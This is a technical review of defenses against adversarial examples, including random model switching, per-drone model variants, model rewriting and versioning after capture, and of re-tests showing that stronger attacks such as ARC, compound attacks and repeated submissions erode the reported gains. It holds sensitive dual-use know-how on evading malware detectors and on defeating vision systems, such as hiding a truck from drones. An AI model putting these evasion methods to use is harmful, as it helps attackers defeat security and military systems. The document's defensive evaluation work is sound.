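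Guesmi and Shafique checked a vision transformer for gradient masking by comparing calculated gradients with measured changes in the loss. In random directions, the two typically differed by 0.005 to 0.008, which they consider small. But the typical gradient had a length of 1.67. If the images were the usual 224 by 224 pixels, that length was spread over about 150,000 color values, and the loss would change at a rate of only about 0.004 in a random direction. The error was at least as large as this rate, so the test is weak evidence of whether the gradients are reliable.

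None of this proves that DRIFT is weak, but its developers ran all the tests, and ADP's reported accuracy of 48% fell to zero when other researchers attacked it. A defender should wait for a comparable outside attack on DRIFT before relying on its reported accuracy after a capture.

### Automated attacks

Outside attacks take expert work, which is one reason many defenses never undergo one. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automatic procedure could replace an attack designed for the particular defense. AI agents have since made that conclusion doubtful. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could break published defenses without human help. The best result on defenses in their original research code was 21%, while one agent broke 75% of a set of simplified exercises. The much stronger models of late 2026 would probably break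 more. These results do not show how often an agent would break DVERGE, TRS or DRIFT, but a defender can no longer assume that an enemy needs a specialist to attack a captured ensemble. The defender can use the same agents to test the ensemble before deploying it.

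## Switching models at random: experiments and re-tests

Randomized selection picks one model at random for each input instead of combining the answers of several. Several research groups have built defenses that do this or that replace the models from time to time. They reported large gains, but later tests with better attacks showed much smaller gains and sometimes none.

### Setting the odds

*MTDeep* (Sengupta, Chakraborti and Kambhampati, 2017) sets the probability of using each model by solving a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a set of probabilities, and the attacker learns them by watching the system, then picks the attack that works best against them. The game also includes ordinary users, who only want correct answers. If no attacks are likely, the system always uses its most accurate model. As attacks become more likely, it randomizes among models that resist different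 attacks.

One test used a pool of three handwritten-digit classifiers: a convolutional network, a simple fully connected network and a recurrent network, which processes the image as a sequence. Sengupta and colleagues crafted a single-step attack on each, with a budget of 0.3 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1. The table gives percentage accuracy under each attack. The last two rows can be calculated from the others.

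| Model that answers | Odds in MTDeep | Attack on convolutional | Attack on fully connected | Attack on recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 27.4% | 11.6 | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| Fully connected | 6.1% | 36.4 | 2.0 | 38.1 |
| Recurrent | 66.5% | 35.7 | 24.1 | 9.7 |
| Random draw with MTDeep's odds | | 29.2 | 29.2 | 29.2 |
| Random draw with equal odds | | 27.9 | 24.5 | 40.8 |

MTDeep chooses among its networks with odds that make all three attacks equally effective, so the attacker gains nothing by choosing one over another. Accuracy on the attacked images was still only about 29%. With equal odds, the attacker would choose the attack on the fully connected network and reduce accuracy to 24.5%. The best single network, the convolutional one, would keep only 11.6% against the attack crafted on it.

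The gain was limited because the attacks transferred so well. To measure this, Sengupta and colleagues defined a score called "differential immunity". For a given attack, let a be the percentage of images on which it fools the most affected model, and b the percentage for the least affected one. The attack's score is

$$\frac{a-b+1}{a+1}$$

and the pool's differential immunity is the lowest score of any attack. The attack on the convolutional network fooled that network on 88.4% of images and the least affected network on 63.6%, which gives (88.4 − 63.6 + 1)/(88.4 + 1) = 0.29. A score near 1 would mean that every attack leaves at least one model almost unharmed. Even that would be weak evidence of a good pool, because an attack that fools every model but one can still score well.

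A larger test on ImageNet photographs used a pool of six networks. Each attack was a single fixed pattern that fools its source network on most images. Accuracy under attack was 42% with random switching, compared with 22% for the best single network. The best selection probabilities were zero for two of the six networks.

The odds matter even more when one model is clearly the strongest. After adversarial training, the convolutional digit network misclassified 20% of images under its worst attack. Choosing a network at random with equal odds would raise the error to about 23%, which is worse than always using the convolutional network. The published accuracy table implies that the best odds, roughly 60% for the convolutional network and 40% for the fully connected one, would lower the error to 16%. The paper's text gives 24% for MTDeep, which is probably the equal-odds result mislabeled.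 One of the attacks used only 20 test images, so differences of a few points mean little.

MTDeep's game includes only attacks crafted on one network at a time. An attacker who knows the pool could craft a single input on all the networks together, and the odds with which MTDeep picks each network are not guaranteed to protect against that.

### Building and replacing the pool

In *MULDEF*, Srisakaokul, Yang and colleagues (2018) tried to make attacks on one model fail on the rest. They trained each new model on the original images plus adversarial examples crafted on every earlier model, and the system picks one model at random for each input. When they trained each new model with adversarial examples from only the most recent model, most attacks fooled two or three of the five models. Using examples from all the earlier models reduced this to no more than one model for most attacks. They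 report that pools of up to five models improved accuracy under white-box attack by 22–74%.

If every attack fooled exactly one of five models, it would succeed 20% of the time against a model chosen at random. But MulDef's training does not make the individual models strong. Srisakaokul and colleagues noticed that the first added model resisted attacks crafted on the original model but did worse against attacks crafted on itself. Their count of fooled models also does not include results for inputs crafted on all five.

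fMTD, the system that trains new models inside each car, uses randomness to create the models and then takes a vote among them. For each layer, Song and colleagues add a random number to every weight, within a range proportional to the layer's smallest and largest weights, and then retrain. With 20 models, the vote gave the correct answer for about 98% of attacked road signs, at the best settings. Disagreement also serves as an alarm. In a preliminary test with 20 separately trained models, about half of the adversarial examples produced conflicting answers. When the models all agreed, they were almost always right.

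The car can start the vote with three of the 20 models, chosen at random, and add others only if too few agree. For road signs, this took between 3 and 8 models on average, depending on how much agreement the designer required. Nearly all attacks failed if a person classified the inputs that triggered the alarm, assuming that the person never made a mistake. About 4% of ordinary signs also triggered the alarm.

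The attacks in these tests were fairly weak. Song and colleagues crafted them on the factory model alone and mostly used changes just large enough to fool it. Larger changes transferred more often. The tests also left out an attack that their threat model allows. The attacker has the training data and knows the method, so they could produce similar models in the same way and craft one input against all of them.

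Morphence replaces its whole pool of models after answering a set number of queries. *Morphence-2.0* (Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete, 2022) describes both the original system and a later version. Each pool has ten models, made by randomly altering a base model's weights and retraining each copy on differently transformed images, such as shifted or rotated ones. Some also get adversarial training. The system runs all ten on each input and returns the most confident model's answer. The later version sends inputs that look unusual to the adversarially trained models and all other inputs to the remaining models.

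The confidence rule lets one model that is confidently wrong override nine that are right. It also makes the answers predictable, since the same input gets the same answer until the pool changes.

The defender has to produce new pools at least as fast as the system uses them up. If K pools are waiting, each serves Q queries, each query takes time T_q and building a new pool takes T_n, the condition is

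$$K\cdot Q\cdot T_q>T_n$$

If a query takes a tenth of a second and a new pool takes an hour to build, each pool must serve more than 36,000 queries when there is one pool in reserve. With five in reserve, the minimum falls to just over 7,200. Amich and colleagues used a limit of 1,000 queries per pool in their tests and prepared five pools for 5,000 queries.

Three of the four attacks were white-box attacks on the base model, so they were transfer attacks against the deployed pool of ten models that answered. An enemy who captures a device carrying the current pool would have much more information to use in an attack.

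### Re-tests on malware detectors

*Effectiveness of Moving Target Defenses for Adversarial Attacks in ML-based Malware Detection* (Rashid and Such, 2023) compared four moving-target defenses on the same task: MTDeep, Morphence, DeepMTD (a later version of fMTD), and StratDef, which Rashid and Such had designed themselves. StratDef builds its pool from several types of model and strategically sets the probability of using each one.

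The detectors classified programs as malicious or harmless based on a list of each program's features, such as the system functions it calls and the permissions it requests. The attacker could add features, and for Android programs also remove some, as long as the changes were expected to preserve the malicious behavior. Rashid and Such used two Android datasets, DREBIN and AndroZoo, and a Windows dataset, SLEIPNIR.

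They assumed two attackers, neither of whom had any of the defense's models or knew that it was a moving-target defense. One could only submit programs and see the verdicts, while the other also had the training data. Both were therefore weaker than an enemy who has captured a device, except that they could query the defense.

For the transfer attack, the attacker who saw only verdicts trained four substitutes on them: a decision tree, a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine. The attacker altered a program until it fooled at least three of the four, and only then sent it to the real detector. Of the programs sent, 96% evaded the weakest defenses on each of the two Android datasets, and 42% did on the Windows dataset. The attacker often needed fewer than 100 verdicts to train useful substitutes.

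The attacker with the training data did not always do better. Substitutes trained on a defense's verdicts could imitate it more closely than substitutes trained on the original data, despite learning from far fewer examples.

Query attacks were even more effective. The attacker copied features from harmless programs into a malicious one until the verdict changed. With no other information, this succeeded 72% of the time on DREBIN, 90% on AndroZoo and 69% on SLEIPNIR, averaged over all the defenses. Evading most defenses took fewer than 100 to 150 queries on average. An attacker with the training data could start with the features most common in harmless programs, which usually reduced the number of queries.

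MTDeep and DeepMTD performed worst, often no better than a single adversarially trained network. In practice, both behaved almost like fixed models. MTDeep's game-theoretic solution always chose the same model, which can happen when one model resists the known attacks best. DeepMTD produces new models only when the system is idle, and its answers hardly varied during the tests.

StratDef and Morphence did better, which Rashid and Such attribute to more varied models and more movement. On AndroZoo, the transfer attack from an attacker who saw only verdicts evaded StratDef less than 1% of the time. The query attack with training data still often evaded both defenses. Since Rashid and Such designed StratDef, others need to confirm its good results. A simple rule that flags a program if any model in a group classifies it as malicious was also hard to evade, but raised too many false alarms to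 be practical.

### Recognizing the defense from its answers

An attacker can find out whether a system switches models by sending the same input many times. Rashid and Such submitted each test program 100 times. MTDeep and DeepMTD mostly gave the same answer every time, as a fixed model would. StratDef's answers varied by an average of 5.7% on DREBIN and 2.7% on SLEIPNIR.

They could also estimate when Morphence would replace its pool by sending one program thousands of times and watching for changes in the verdict. One verdict lasted only from about the 7,000th query to the 8,000th, so a pool could serve no more than about 1,000 queries. An attacker who knows this can finish before the pool changes. Many of the query attacks needed far fewer than 1,000 queries, so the replacement often came too late to stop them.

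Rashid and Such recommend switching models based on time or chance, because attackers can trigger or avoid switches that depend on the number of queries. This is harder to do against a drone, because an enemy rarely sees its model's answers. However, an enemy who captures the drone can read the switching rule from its software.

### Why standard attacks overstated the gains

In image classification, researchers usually tested random model selection with projected gradient descent, adapted to average the loss over all the models in the pool. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that this attack can fail even when a simple attack would succeed.

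Suppose a system picks one of two models with equal probability. The models' gradients are perpendicular, and each model's boundary lies 0.8 units from the image. The attacker may move the image by 1 unit. Moving straight toward one boundary crosses it and fools the system half the time. But a full step along the average of the two gradients moves the image only 0.71 units closer to each boundary and crosses neither. A tester who used the average gradient would wrongly conclude that the system is safe.

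If the gradients point in opposite directions, their average can be zero. Suppose two models have scores 1 + x and 1 − x, where a positive score is correct. At x = 0, both models are right and their gradients cancel, so the attack does not move. Yet moving to x = 2 would make the second model wrong, and moving to x = −2 would make the first wrong.

Averaging the loss across models suits an attack on an ensemble that combines its members' outputs, because the attacker has to change the combined answer. When the defense selects one model at random, the attacker's chance of success is the total selection probability of the models that the input fools. A change to the input that makes every model less certain can raise the average loss without making any of them wrong.

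Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called ARC to deal with this. It goes through the models one by one, starting with the one most likely to answer. For each model, it estimates the nearest decision boundary and adjusts the current change to cross it, within the allowed step size. It keeps the adjustment only if the system's expected accuracy does not rise. For linear models with two classes, they prove that if all the models classify an input correctly, ARC will find a permitted change that fools at least one of them whenever one exists. They have no such proof for neural networks.

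They tested ARC on pairs of networks trained with a method that Pinot and colleagues had proposed alongside their theorems on random classifiers. The first network gets ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on adversarial examples crafted on the first. The system uses the first network about 90% of the time. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, with a perturbation budget of 4 for ImageNet and 8 for the other datasets on the 0-to-255 scale.

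| Dataset | First network alone, standard attack | Random pair, standard attack | First network alone, ARC | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.6 | 66.0 | 49.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 42.4 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 33.4 | 18.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 35.9 | 21.0 | 19.5 |

Under the standard attack, the random pair seemed to gain 11 to 15 percentage points. Under ARC, a stronger attack, it did slightly worse than the first network alone on three datasets and slightly better on SVHN. Dbouk and Shanbhag emphasize a larger loss on CIFAR-10, from 45.7% to 40.7%, but they tested the single network with the standard attack and the pair with ARC. With ARC on both, the loss is less than 2 points. Almost all of the reported gain therefore came from the choice of attack.

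The second network helps explain the result. It resisted attacks crafted on the first network but misclassified every image under attacks crafted on itself, so it was easy to attack whenever it was drawn.

Running the standard attack for longer would not have revealed the problem, although extra attempts had helped to expose earlier defenses such as ADP. When Dbouk and Shanbhag gave the attack random starting points and ten attempts per image, the pair's measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 61.1% to 63.0%. The extra attempts increased the average loss more but fooled fewer models.

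Another test drew at random from three networks trained with DVERGE, the method that gives ensemble members different fragile features. Each network correctly classified about 87% of images attacked through another member. With a budget of 8, the random draw kept 43.4% accuracy under the standard attack but only 14.9% under ARC. Accuracy would have stayed near two thirds if each attacked image could fool only one network. At 14.9%, each image fooled more than two of the three on average, so low transfer between pairs did not prevent an attack on several networks at once.

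This casts further doubt on the results for DRIFT, whose developers also tested random model choice against an attack that averages the models' gradients. Dbouk and Shanbhag warn that training models to have dissimilar gradients can inflate robustness scores under such an attack, so DRIFT needs a test with an attack like ARC.

### Repeated attempts

Random choice also gives an attacker a reason to try the same input again. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. If a randomized system classifies an input correctly with probability p each time, and the draws are independent, the probability that it does so N times in a row is

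$$p^N$$

With p = 0.8 and N = 10, this is about 0.11, so the attacker has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, without improving the input or knowing anything about the models. A fixed classifier with 80% accuracy gets the same 80% of inputs right every time, so resubmitting the same input doesn't help the attacker.

The 11% applies to an input that the system classifies correctly 80% of the time, not to every test set with an average accuracy of 80%. Suppose the system always classifies half of the inputs correctly and classifies each of the others correctly 60% of the time. Its average accuracy is also 80%, but after ten attempts per input, about half of the inputs have never fooled it. The danger from repeated attempts depends on how many inputs fool some of the models but not all.

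StratDef was the only defense in the malware study whose output often changed when a successful attack was repeated. On the Windows data, a program that had evaded it once did so again 53% of the time on average. A program with exactly that success rate would have about a 98% chance of evading it at least once in five attempts.

Lucas and colleagues tested the argument on randomized smoothing, a defense that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a vote on the results. They compared it with a version that always uses the same noise. As the number of attempts grew, the randomized version's accuracy fell below that of the fixed one, even with 100 noisy copies per vote. This defense uses only one model, but the argument applies equally to a defense that picks a model at random from a pool each time.

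Lucas and colleagues also tested whether randomness helps against a single white-box attack. For smoothing and another noise-based defense, the fixed versions were about as robust as the random ones. The third defense, DiffPure, adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator. Its robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the cleaning step. That is fair, but the 21-point drop with fixed noise suggests that varying the noise also helped, unless it only made the attack harder to carry out.

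If each drone keeps a fixed variant, an input that fails against one drone will keep failing against it under the same conditions, but the attacker can still try the input across the fleet. If each of ten independently chosen variants has an 80% chance of resisting the input, there is again an 89% chance that at least one will not. On average, the input fools two of the ten, and it will keep working against those two until someone replaces their models.

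### When switching still helps

Lucas and colleagues assume that attempts take few resources and carry little risk, and that one success is enough. Switching is more useful where those conditions do not hold. An attacker with a 20% chance of success per attempt has a 36% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts and a 49% chance in three. Someone who can make only one attempt at a checkpoint, for example, cannot use the Nag Factor.

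Losses from failed attempts also deter attackers, because they can't know in advance which attempts will fail when the model is chosen at random. With a 20% chance of success, an attacker gains on average only if success is worth more than four times the loss from failure.

When a defender's drone is looking for a hidden truck, repetition can favor the defender, because the drone may take many pictures and the attack has to work on nearly all of them. Suppose the drone picks a model at random for each frame, and a patterned sheet over the truck fools four of the five models in the pool. The sheet then fools the drone in ten consecutive frames only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the time. If the drone always used one of the four vulnerable models, the sheet could hide the truck in every frame. Switching doesn't help if the sheet fools all five models. The defender must also control false alarms,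 because an independent 1% chance of a false detection in each frame adds up to a nearly 10% chance of at least one in ten frames.

Song and colleagues note that some vision systems already classify frames separately and combine the results over time. If such a system switched models between frames, it would get some of the benefit of an ensemble while running only one model per frame.

Replacing the pool of models helps against slow attackers if the new models are in use before the attack is ready. The new models must also differ enough from the old ones, since an attack crafted on the old models may transfer.

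## A different model on each platform, and replacement after capture

If each drone carries only its own variant of the model, an enemy who captures one needs attacks developed on that variant to work on the others. Several research groups have built variants for this situation, or for the closely related one in which a company has to replace a leaked model. They tested image classifiers on digitally altered, mostly small images, so their results provide little direct evidence about object detectors or printed patches.

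### Training the variants together

Abdelnabi and Fritz train 3 to 8 copies of one network together on CIFAR-10 and penalize attacks that transfer between them. For variants i and j, with losses L_i and L_j, the main penalty is

$$\max\big(L_i(x+\varepsilon\nabla_x L_j,\,y)-L_i(x,y),\;0\big)$$

The training procedure moves the image x along variant j's gradient and measures how much this raises variant i's loss. If the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the penalty is 0.6. If the loss falls, the penalty is zero, so unlike GAL, this method doesn't reward gradients that point in opposite directions. A second penalty does the same for attacks that use only the sign of each gradient component. The procedure adds up both penalties over all pairs of variants. When there are five or more variants, it uses three randomly chosen ones at a time.

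For about the first eight passes through the data, the procedure also penalizes small angles between the variants' gradients. In a test with three variants, the variants that the attacker did not hold had only 21% accuracy with this penalty alone, 85.9% with the transfer penalties alone, and 96.2% with both. The difference between the two kinds of penalty fits the theory of transfer, because the angle describes the two losses only at the original image, while the transfer penalties measure what happens after the image has changed.

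The table gives the percent accuracy of the variants that the attacker does not hold. For comparison, the last column shows three networks given ordinary adversarial training from different random seeds. The first two attacks had a budget of 0.031, or about 8 on the 0-to-255 scale.

| Attack crafted on one variant | Set of 3 | Set of 8 | 3 adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 95.8 | 89.9 | 59.0 |
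| Momentum, 20 steps | 96.2 | 83.7 | 34.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 89.5 | 79.1 | 8.3 |
| Elastic net, high confidence | 80.8 | 82.8 | 13.2 |

The last two attacks push the image well past the source model's boundary, with no fixed limit on the size of the change. Fooling an adversarially trained network probably took larger changes, which would also transfer better, so those two rows exaggerate the variants' advantage. The averages also hide weak pairs. In the set of eight, accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack had a standard deviation of almost 19 points across pairs.

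### What captures do to the fleet

The captured variant itself has no protection, and its accuracy under attack falls to about zero. Suppose a large fleet has equal numbers of drones with each of eight variants, and the enemy captures one drone. Under the 20-step PGD attack, the average accuracy across the fleet is then

$$\tfrac{1}{8}\times 0+\tfrac{7}{8}\times 89.9\%\approx 78.7\%$$

This average applies when many drones share each variant. If the fleet had eight drones, each with its own variant, the remaining seven would keep the full 89.9%. The adversarially trained networks averaged about 55% in the same test. Their accuracy on unaltered images was 85%, compared with 93.5% for the eight variants.

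Further captures erode this advantage. Abdelnabi and Fritz crafted compound attacks on a set of four variants by averaging the outputs of the captured ones. Every captured variant fell to about zero, but the others resisted as well as before. Even when the attacker held three of the four, the last one kept 97% or 98% accuracy in the two cases they report. If that held for larger sets, a fleet with n variants that has lost c drones at random would have an average accuracy of about

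$$a\left(1-\tfrac{1}{n}\right)^c$$

where a is the accuracy of a variant that the enemy doesn't hold. With eight variants and a = 89.9%, the average is 53% after four losses and 31% after eight. On average, the enemy would have all eight variants after about 22 captures. Adversarial training fares better as losses mount. The published averages imply that an adversarially trained network keeps about 45% accuracy even when the attacker has its weights, and the fleet of variants would fall to that level after about five losses.

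More variants would slow the decline. With 50 variants of the same quality, the fleet's average would still be about 76% after eight losses. But nobody has shown that this method can produce 50. Abdelnabi and Fritz measured 95.1% accuracy under transfer attacks when they trained five variants together. When they instead froze four trained variants and added a fifth, that accuracy fell to 88.7%, and accuracy on unaltered images also fell. A defender who wants one more variant may therefore have to retrain the whole set.

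The strong resistance to compound attacks is also in doubt. In *Post-breach Recovery*, Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022) re-tested the method as a source of replacement models. They deployed one variant at a time, leaked it to the attacker and switched to the next. They counted how many leaks the system survived before compound attacks on the leaked variants succeeded more than 20% of the time. The average was 1.4 to 1.7 leaks on CIFAR-10, depending on the attack, and less than one on ImageNet. Also varying the network design and optimizer made little difference. TRS variants, which have smooth and dissimilar gradients, survived less than one leak on average in every test.

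Shan and colleagues used the original code, but their variants were 86% accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 93.5% or more that Abdelnabi and Fritz reported, so the two groups did not test equivalent models. However, Shan and colleagues' attacks aimed for a particular wrong label, which usually makes transfer harder. Given these differences, the 97% result for the last of four variants may not be typical.

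Abdelnabi and Fritz also crafted all their attacks on members of the set, and they had trained each variant to resist attacks computed from the other variants' gradients. That training did not cover a model that the enemy trains separately, so attacks crafted on such a model might exploit weaknesses that all eight variants share.

### Rewriting one trained model

The surest way to get two different models is to use different data, network designs and training procedures, but the defender then has to do everything twice, including fixing bugs (*Publishing Efficient On-device Models Increases Adversarial Vulnerability*, 2022). In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead turn one finished model into many different copies without retraining it. They consider a company that sells a model to many buyers, one of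 whom searches their own copy for attacks that will work on the others.

Their first method adds a small component called an "attractor" to the model. The attractor is generated from a secret seed and also gives each class a score. The copy's answer depends on the sum of the two sets of scores. In the better of two designs, the attractor's scores depend on how close the image lies to points on a fine grid along secret directions, so tiny changes to the image can raise or lower them steeply. An attacker looking for the smallest change that alters the answer tends to find one of these steep places. Other copies have their steep places elsewhere, so the same change often has no effect on them.

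The second method mixes the model's own scores. Each class gets its own score plus, for example, 0.8 times the score of a partner class, and the partners differ from copy to copy. Suppose an altered picture of a truck scores 0.8 for "truck", 0.2 for "car" and zero for everything else. In a copy where car's partner is truck, "car" gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. If truck's partner is ship, "truck" stays at 0.80, so the copy outputs "car". In another copy, where frog's partner is truck, "frog" gets only 0.64 and the copy outputs "truck", so the attack fails to transfer even though both copies contain the same model.

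The table gives the percentage of successful attacks on one copy that also worked on another, using CIFAR-10 images.

| How the copies differ | Boundary attack | HopSkipJump | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from a new seed | 5.5 | 5.8 | 27.0 |
| Mixed scores | 22.7 | 34.0 | 20.5 |
| Attractor | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.2 |
| Retrained, then mixed scores | 5.4 | 4.5 | 13.1 |
| Retrained, then attractor | 3.7 | 2.5 | 5.3 |

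Attractors worked better than retraining against all three attacks. Mixed scores worked worse than retraining against two of them, and against all three on traffic signs. Copies with attractors or mixed scores were about two percentage points less accurate than the original on unaltered CIFAR-10 images.

These rates probably overstate how well the defense works. All three attacks look for the smallest change that alters the output, so they stop just past the attacked copy's boundary, as did the attack that Katzir and Elovici used on digits. In the truck example, the attack worked on the first copy while the underlying model still gave "truck" 0.8 and "car" 0.2. If the attacker continues until the underlying model gives "car" 0.9 and "truck" 0.1, "car" has at least 0.9 in every copy. No other class can get more than 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82, so every copy outputs "car".

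An attractor can also hide weaknesses from the attacker's search without removing them, a problem similar to gradient masking. The boundary attack succeeded on only 59% of images against copies with attractors, compared with 97% for retrained copies. A defender would therefore want the copies tested with larger changes and better-informed attacks.

The main problem with captured equipment is that all the copies share one underlying model. Jiyi Zhang and colleagues assume that buyers can submit images and see labels but cannot read the weights, for instance because the weights are in tamper-proof hardware. An enemy who gets past that protection could detach the attractor, or undo the mixing, and attack the shared model directly. Retraining each copy before rewriting it avoids this but gives up the method's main advantage.

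Jiyi Zhang and colleagues also tested collusion among several buyers. The attacker had the weights of every colluder's copy, averaged the copies' outputs, looked for the nearest boundary of the combined model, and kept only images that fooled every colluder's copy. The attack worked on the victim's copy more often as the number of colluders grew. Retrained copies with attractors resisted better than retrained copies without them, but this advantage shrank steadily with more colluders. The attack again stops near the boundary, and it averages the attractors instead of removing them, so a more determined group could probably do better. A follow-up, *Adaptive Attractors* (2023), proposes a defense against collusion, but it also assumes that the attackers see only labels.

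*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VeilNN, a newer system for protecting models in phone apps, which attackers can unpack to read the weights. VeilNN gives each user a different copy of the model by splitting and merging layers, adding groups of units whose effects cancel out, and slightly altering the weights. Splitting a layer without changing its output may hide the original design, but it cannot stop an adversarial example, because the model's output for every image stays the same. The protection against transfer therefore has to come mainly from the altered weights.

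At the recommended strength, attacks crafted on one VeilNN copy still fooled other copies 45.5% of the time. Attacks crafted on the original model, from which all the copies derive, fooled them 80.0% of the time. The paper warns that an attacker might reconstruct the original by comparing copies from several devices, so a few captures could be much more damaging than one. The alterations also reduced accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 3.3%.

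Attacks fooled other VeilNN copies 43% to 65% of the time, depending on the budget, and retrained models 56% to 70% of the time. The rates for retrained models are far above the 5% to 27% that Jiyi Zhang and colleagues measured. The models and attacks differed, but attacks that stop at the boundary probably explain part of the gap.

*Model Exposure on One Device Endangers Others* also gives a theoretical bound on an attack's success, but the bound does not establish much protection. VeilNN changes how strongly each layer stretches its input in different directions. The bound is proportional to the cosine between the two copies' lists of stretching factors, and its derivation assumes that each factor changes only slightly. If no factor changes by more than 10%, the cosine is at least about 0.98, so the bound is almost the same as for identical copies.

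### Catching attacks on retired models

A defender who knows that a model has been captured can retire it. Shan and colleagues designed a system called Neo for this purpose. Neo trains each new version from scratch on the original data plus generated images unrelated to the task. It assigns these images to the existing labels differently for each version. For example, one version might be trained to label a certain kind of road sign as a cat, and the next to label it as a ship. The extra images hardly affect accuracy on the real task, but they change the model's loss on inputs between and beyond the ordinary examples.

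The shift does not stop attacks by itself. Without further protection, attacks on leaked versions succeeded against the next one 86.6% of the time on average. Neo therefore adds a filter that looks for signs that someone crafted an input on an old model. The filter runs the input through the new version F and every leaked version F_j, takes the new version's answer y, and calculates

$$\Delta(x)=\max_j\big[\ell(F(x),y)-\ell(F_j(x),y)\big]$$

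where ℓ is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to y. Suppose an attack makes a leaked model 99% sure that a truck is a car. The new version also answers "car", but with a probability of only 40%. The losses are 0.01 and 0.92, so Δ is 0.91. For an ordinary picture of a car, the two versions might give 98% and 97%, for a difference of about 0.01. The filter flags any input above a threshold that the defender sets using ordinary images.

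With a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of ordinary images, the filter caught at least 99.3% of attacks after one leak. The difference in loss shrinks when an attacker crafts one input on many leaked versions, because the input no longer fits any one of them as closely. After seven leaks, the filter caught 81% of attacks on CIFAR-10. Neo survived an average of 7 to 11 leaks before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time, but only about four when Shan and colleagues allowed no false alarms. A 5% false-alarm rate would be a problem for a drone, because at ten frames a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average.

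Stronger attacks were easier to catch because they fitted the leaked models more closely. An attacker could use weaker attacks to avoid detection, but these transferred less often. In one test, the attacker moved each input away from the point where it worked best on the leaked models. Fewer than 36% of these attacks transferred, and 37% of those that did evaded the filter. A more effective method undid the leaked model's training on its unrelated images, then trained it on new ones to create the attacker's own version. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the number of leaks that Neo survived from 7.1 to 5.4. Shan and colleagues designed all these attacks themselves and expect that better ones are possible.

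The filter also creates a weakness that matters more for drones than for a company's server. It compares losses using every retired model, so every drone would have to carry them all. An enemy who captures one drone late in a conflict would get the current model and all its predecessors. Neo's developers acknowledge that this makes compound attacks easier and that the filter's computing time grows with each leak.

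### Choosing the next version

*Towards Scalable and Robust Model Versioning* (Ding, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, describes an attempt to make the versions themselves resist transfer. Neo chooses its unrelated images at random, whereas Ding and colleagues design theirs using the original model's feature space, the list of internal values from which the model makes its final decision. They pick a point in that space well away from the ordinary examples, then alter generated images until the model's internal values are close to it. They give all these images the same label and train the new version on them along with the real data. This is meant to push the decision boundary in one direction, while varied images might push it in several directions that cancel out.

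The researchers trained 50 candidate versions. After each leak, they crafted compound attacks on all the leaked versions, tested them on the remaining candidates, and deployed the most resistant one. Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images was 91.4%, compared with 92.1% for the original model.

Among the eight versions in the chosen sequence, an attack crafted on one version fooled a different version on average 19% of the time for CIFAR-10, 13% for skin-cancer images and 2% for faces. Compound attacks succeeded much more often. The table gives their success rates on CIFAR-10 in percent, with a budget of 0.03. A "cautious" attacker uses an image only if it fools every leaked version, while the ordinary attacker requires it to fool at least one.

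| Leaked versions the attacker holds | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker | 7 | 26 | 35 | 51 | 61 | 71 | 75 |
| Cautious attacker | 7 | 27 | 36 | 54 | 66 | 77 | 84 |
| Ordinary attacker, with Neo's filter | 1 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 25 | 25 | 22 |
| Cautious attacker, with Neo's filter | 2 | 6 | 10 | 21 | 25 | 27 | 28 |

Ordinary compound attacks therefore succeeded against the eighth version 75.2% of the time without the filter and 22.5% with it. By Shan and colleagues' 20% standard, the new versions withstand only one leak without the filter and about four with it.

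The compound attack succeeded far more often than the low average for single-source attacks would suggest. If an attacker with seven leaked versions made a separate image from each, and each image had an independent 19% chance of success, at least one would work about 77% of the time. The compound attack did almost as well with a single image, which matters to an enemy who can put only one pattern on a truck.

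Ding and colleagues illustrate the limit with straight-line classifiers in two dimensions. Each line misclassifies the points in some region, and successful attacks must lie there. Two lines that slope in opposite directions can have separate regions, so no attack works on both. In their construction, the third line runs parallel to the first, and its region overlaps the one the attacker already knows. In one example, their bound on compound transfer is zero for two versions and 17% for four, and it keeps rising as they add more. Real networks have far more dimensions in which to differ, but the experiments show the same kind of decline in protection.

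The tests also cast doubt on Neo's earlier results. With seven versions leaked, compound attacks on CIFAR-10 beat Neo and its filter 56% of the time. Shan and colleagues had reported that Neo could withstand about seven leaks before attacks succeeded more than 20% of the time. One possible reason for the difference is that Ding and colleagues counted only attacks that had already fooled at least one leaked version. Whatever the reason, Neo's reported average of 7 to 11 leaks is not a safe figure for planning.

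Each version also protects only the classes the defender chooses. Protecting the class "car" means resisting attacks that try to get other things labeled as cars, and the main tests protected a single class. With three protected classes instead of one, the attack success rate against the eighth version rose from 75% to 86% without the filter and from 22.5% to 27% with it. Someone hiding a truck will accept any wrong label, so the defender would have to protect every class except "truck". Ding and colleagues say preparing candidates for many classes takes heavy computation, which is why they did not test their method on ImageNet.

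### Noticing the loss and guarding the data

Ding and colleagues assume that a company would notice each leak through access logs, intrusion alarms or the damage that attacks cause. Drone operators, however, usually know only that a drone is gone, not whether it burned, sank or reached an enemy laboratory intact. They could treat every loss as a capture, but a sequence of eight versions would then last for only seven losses.

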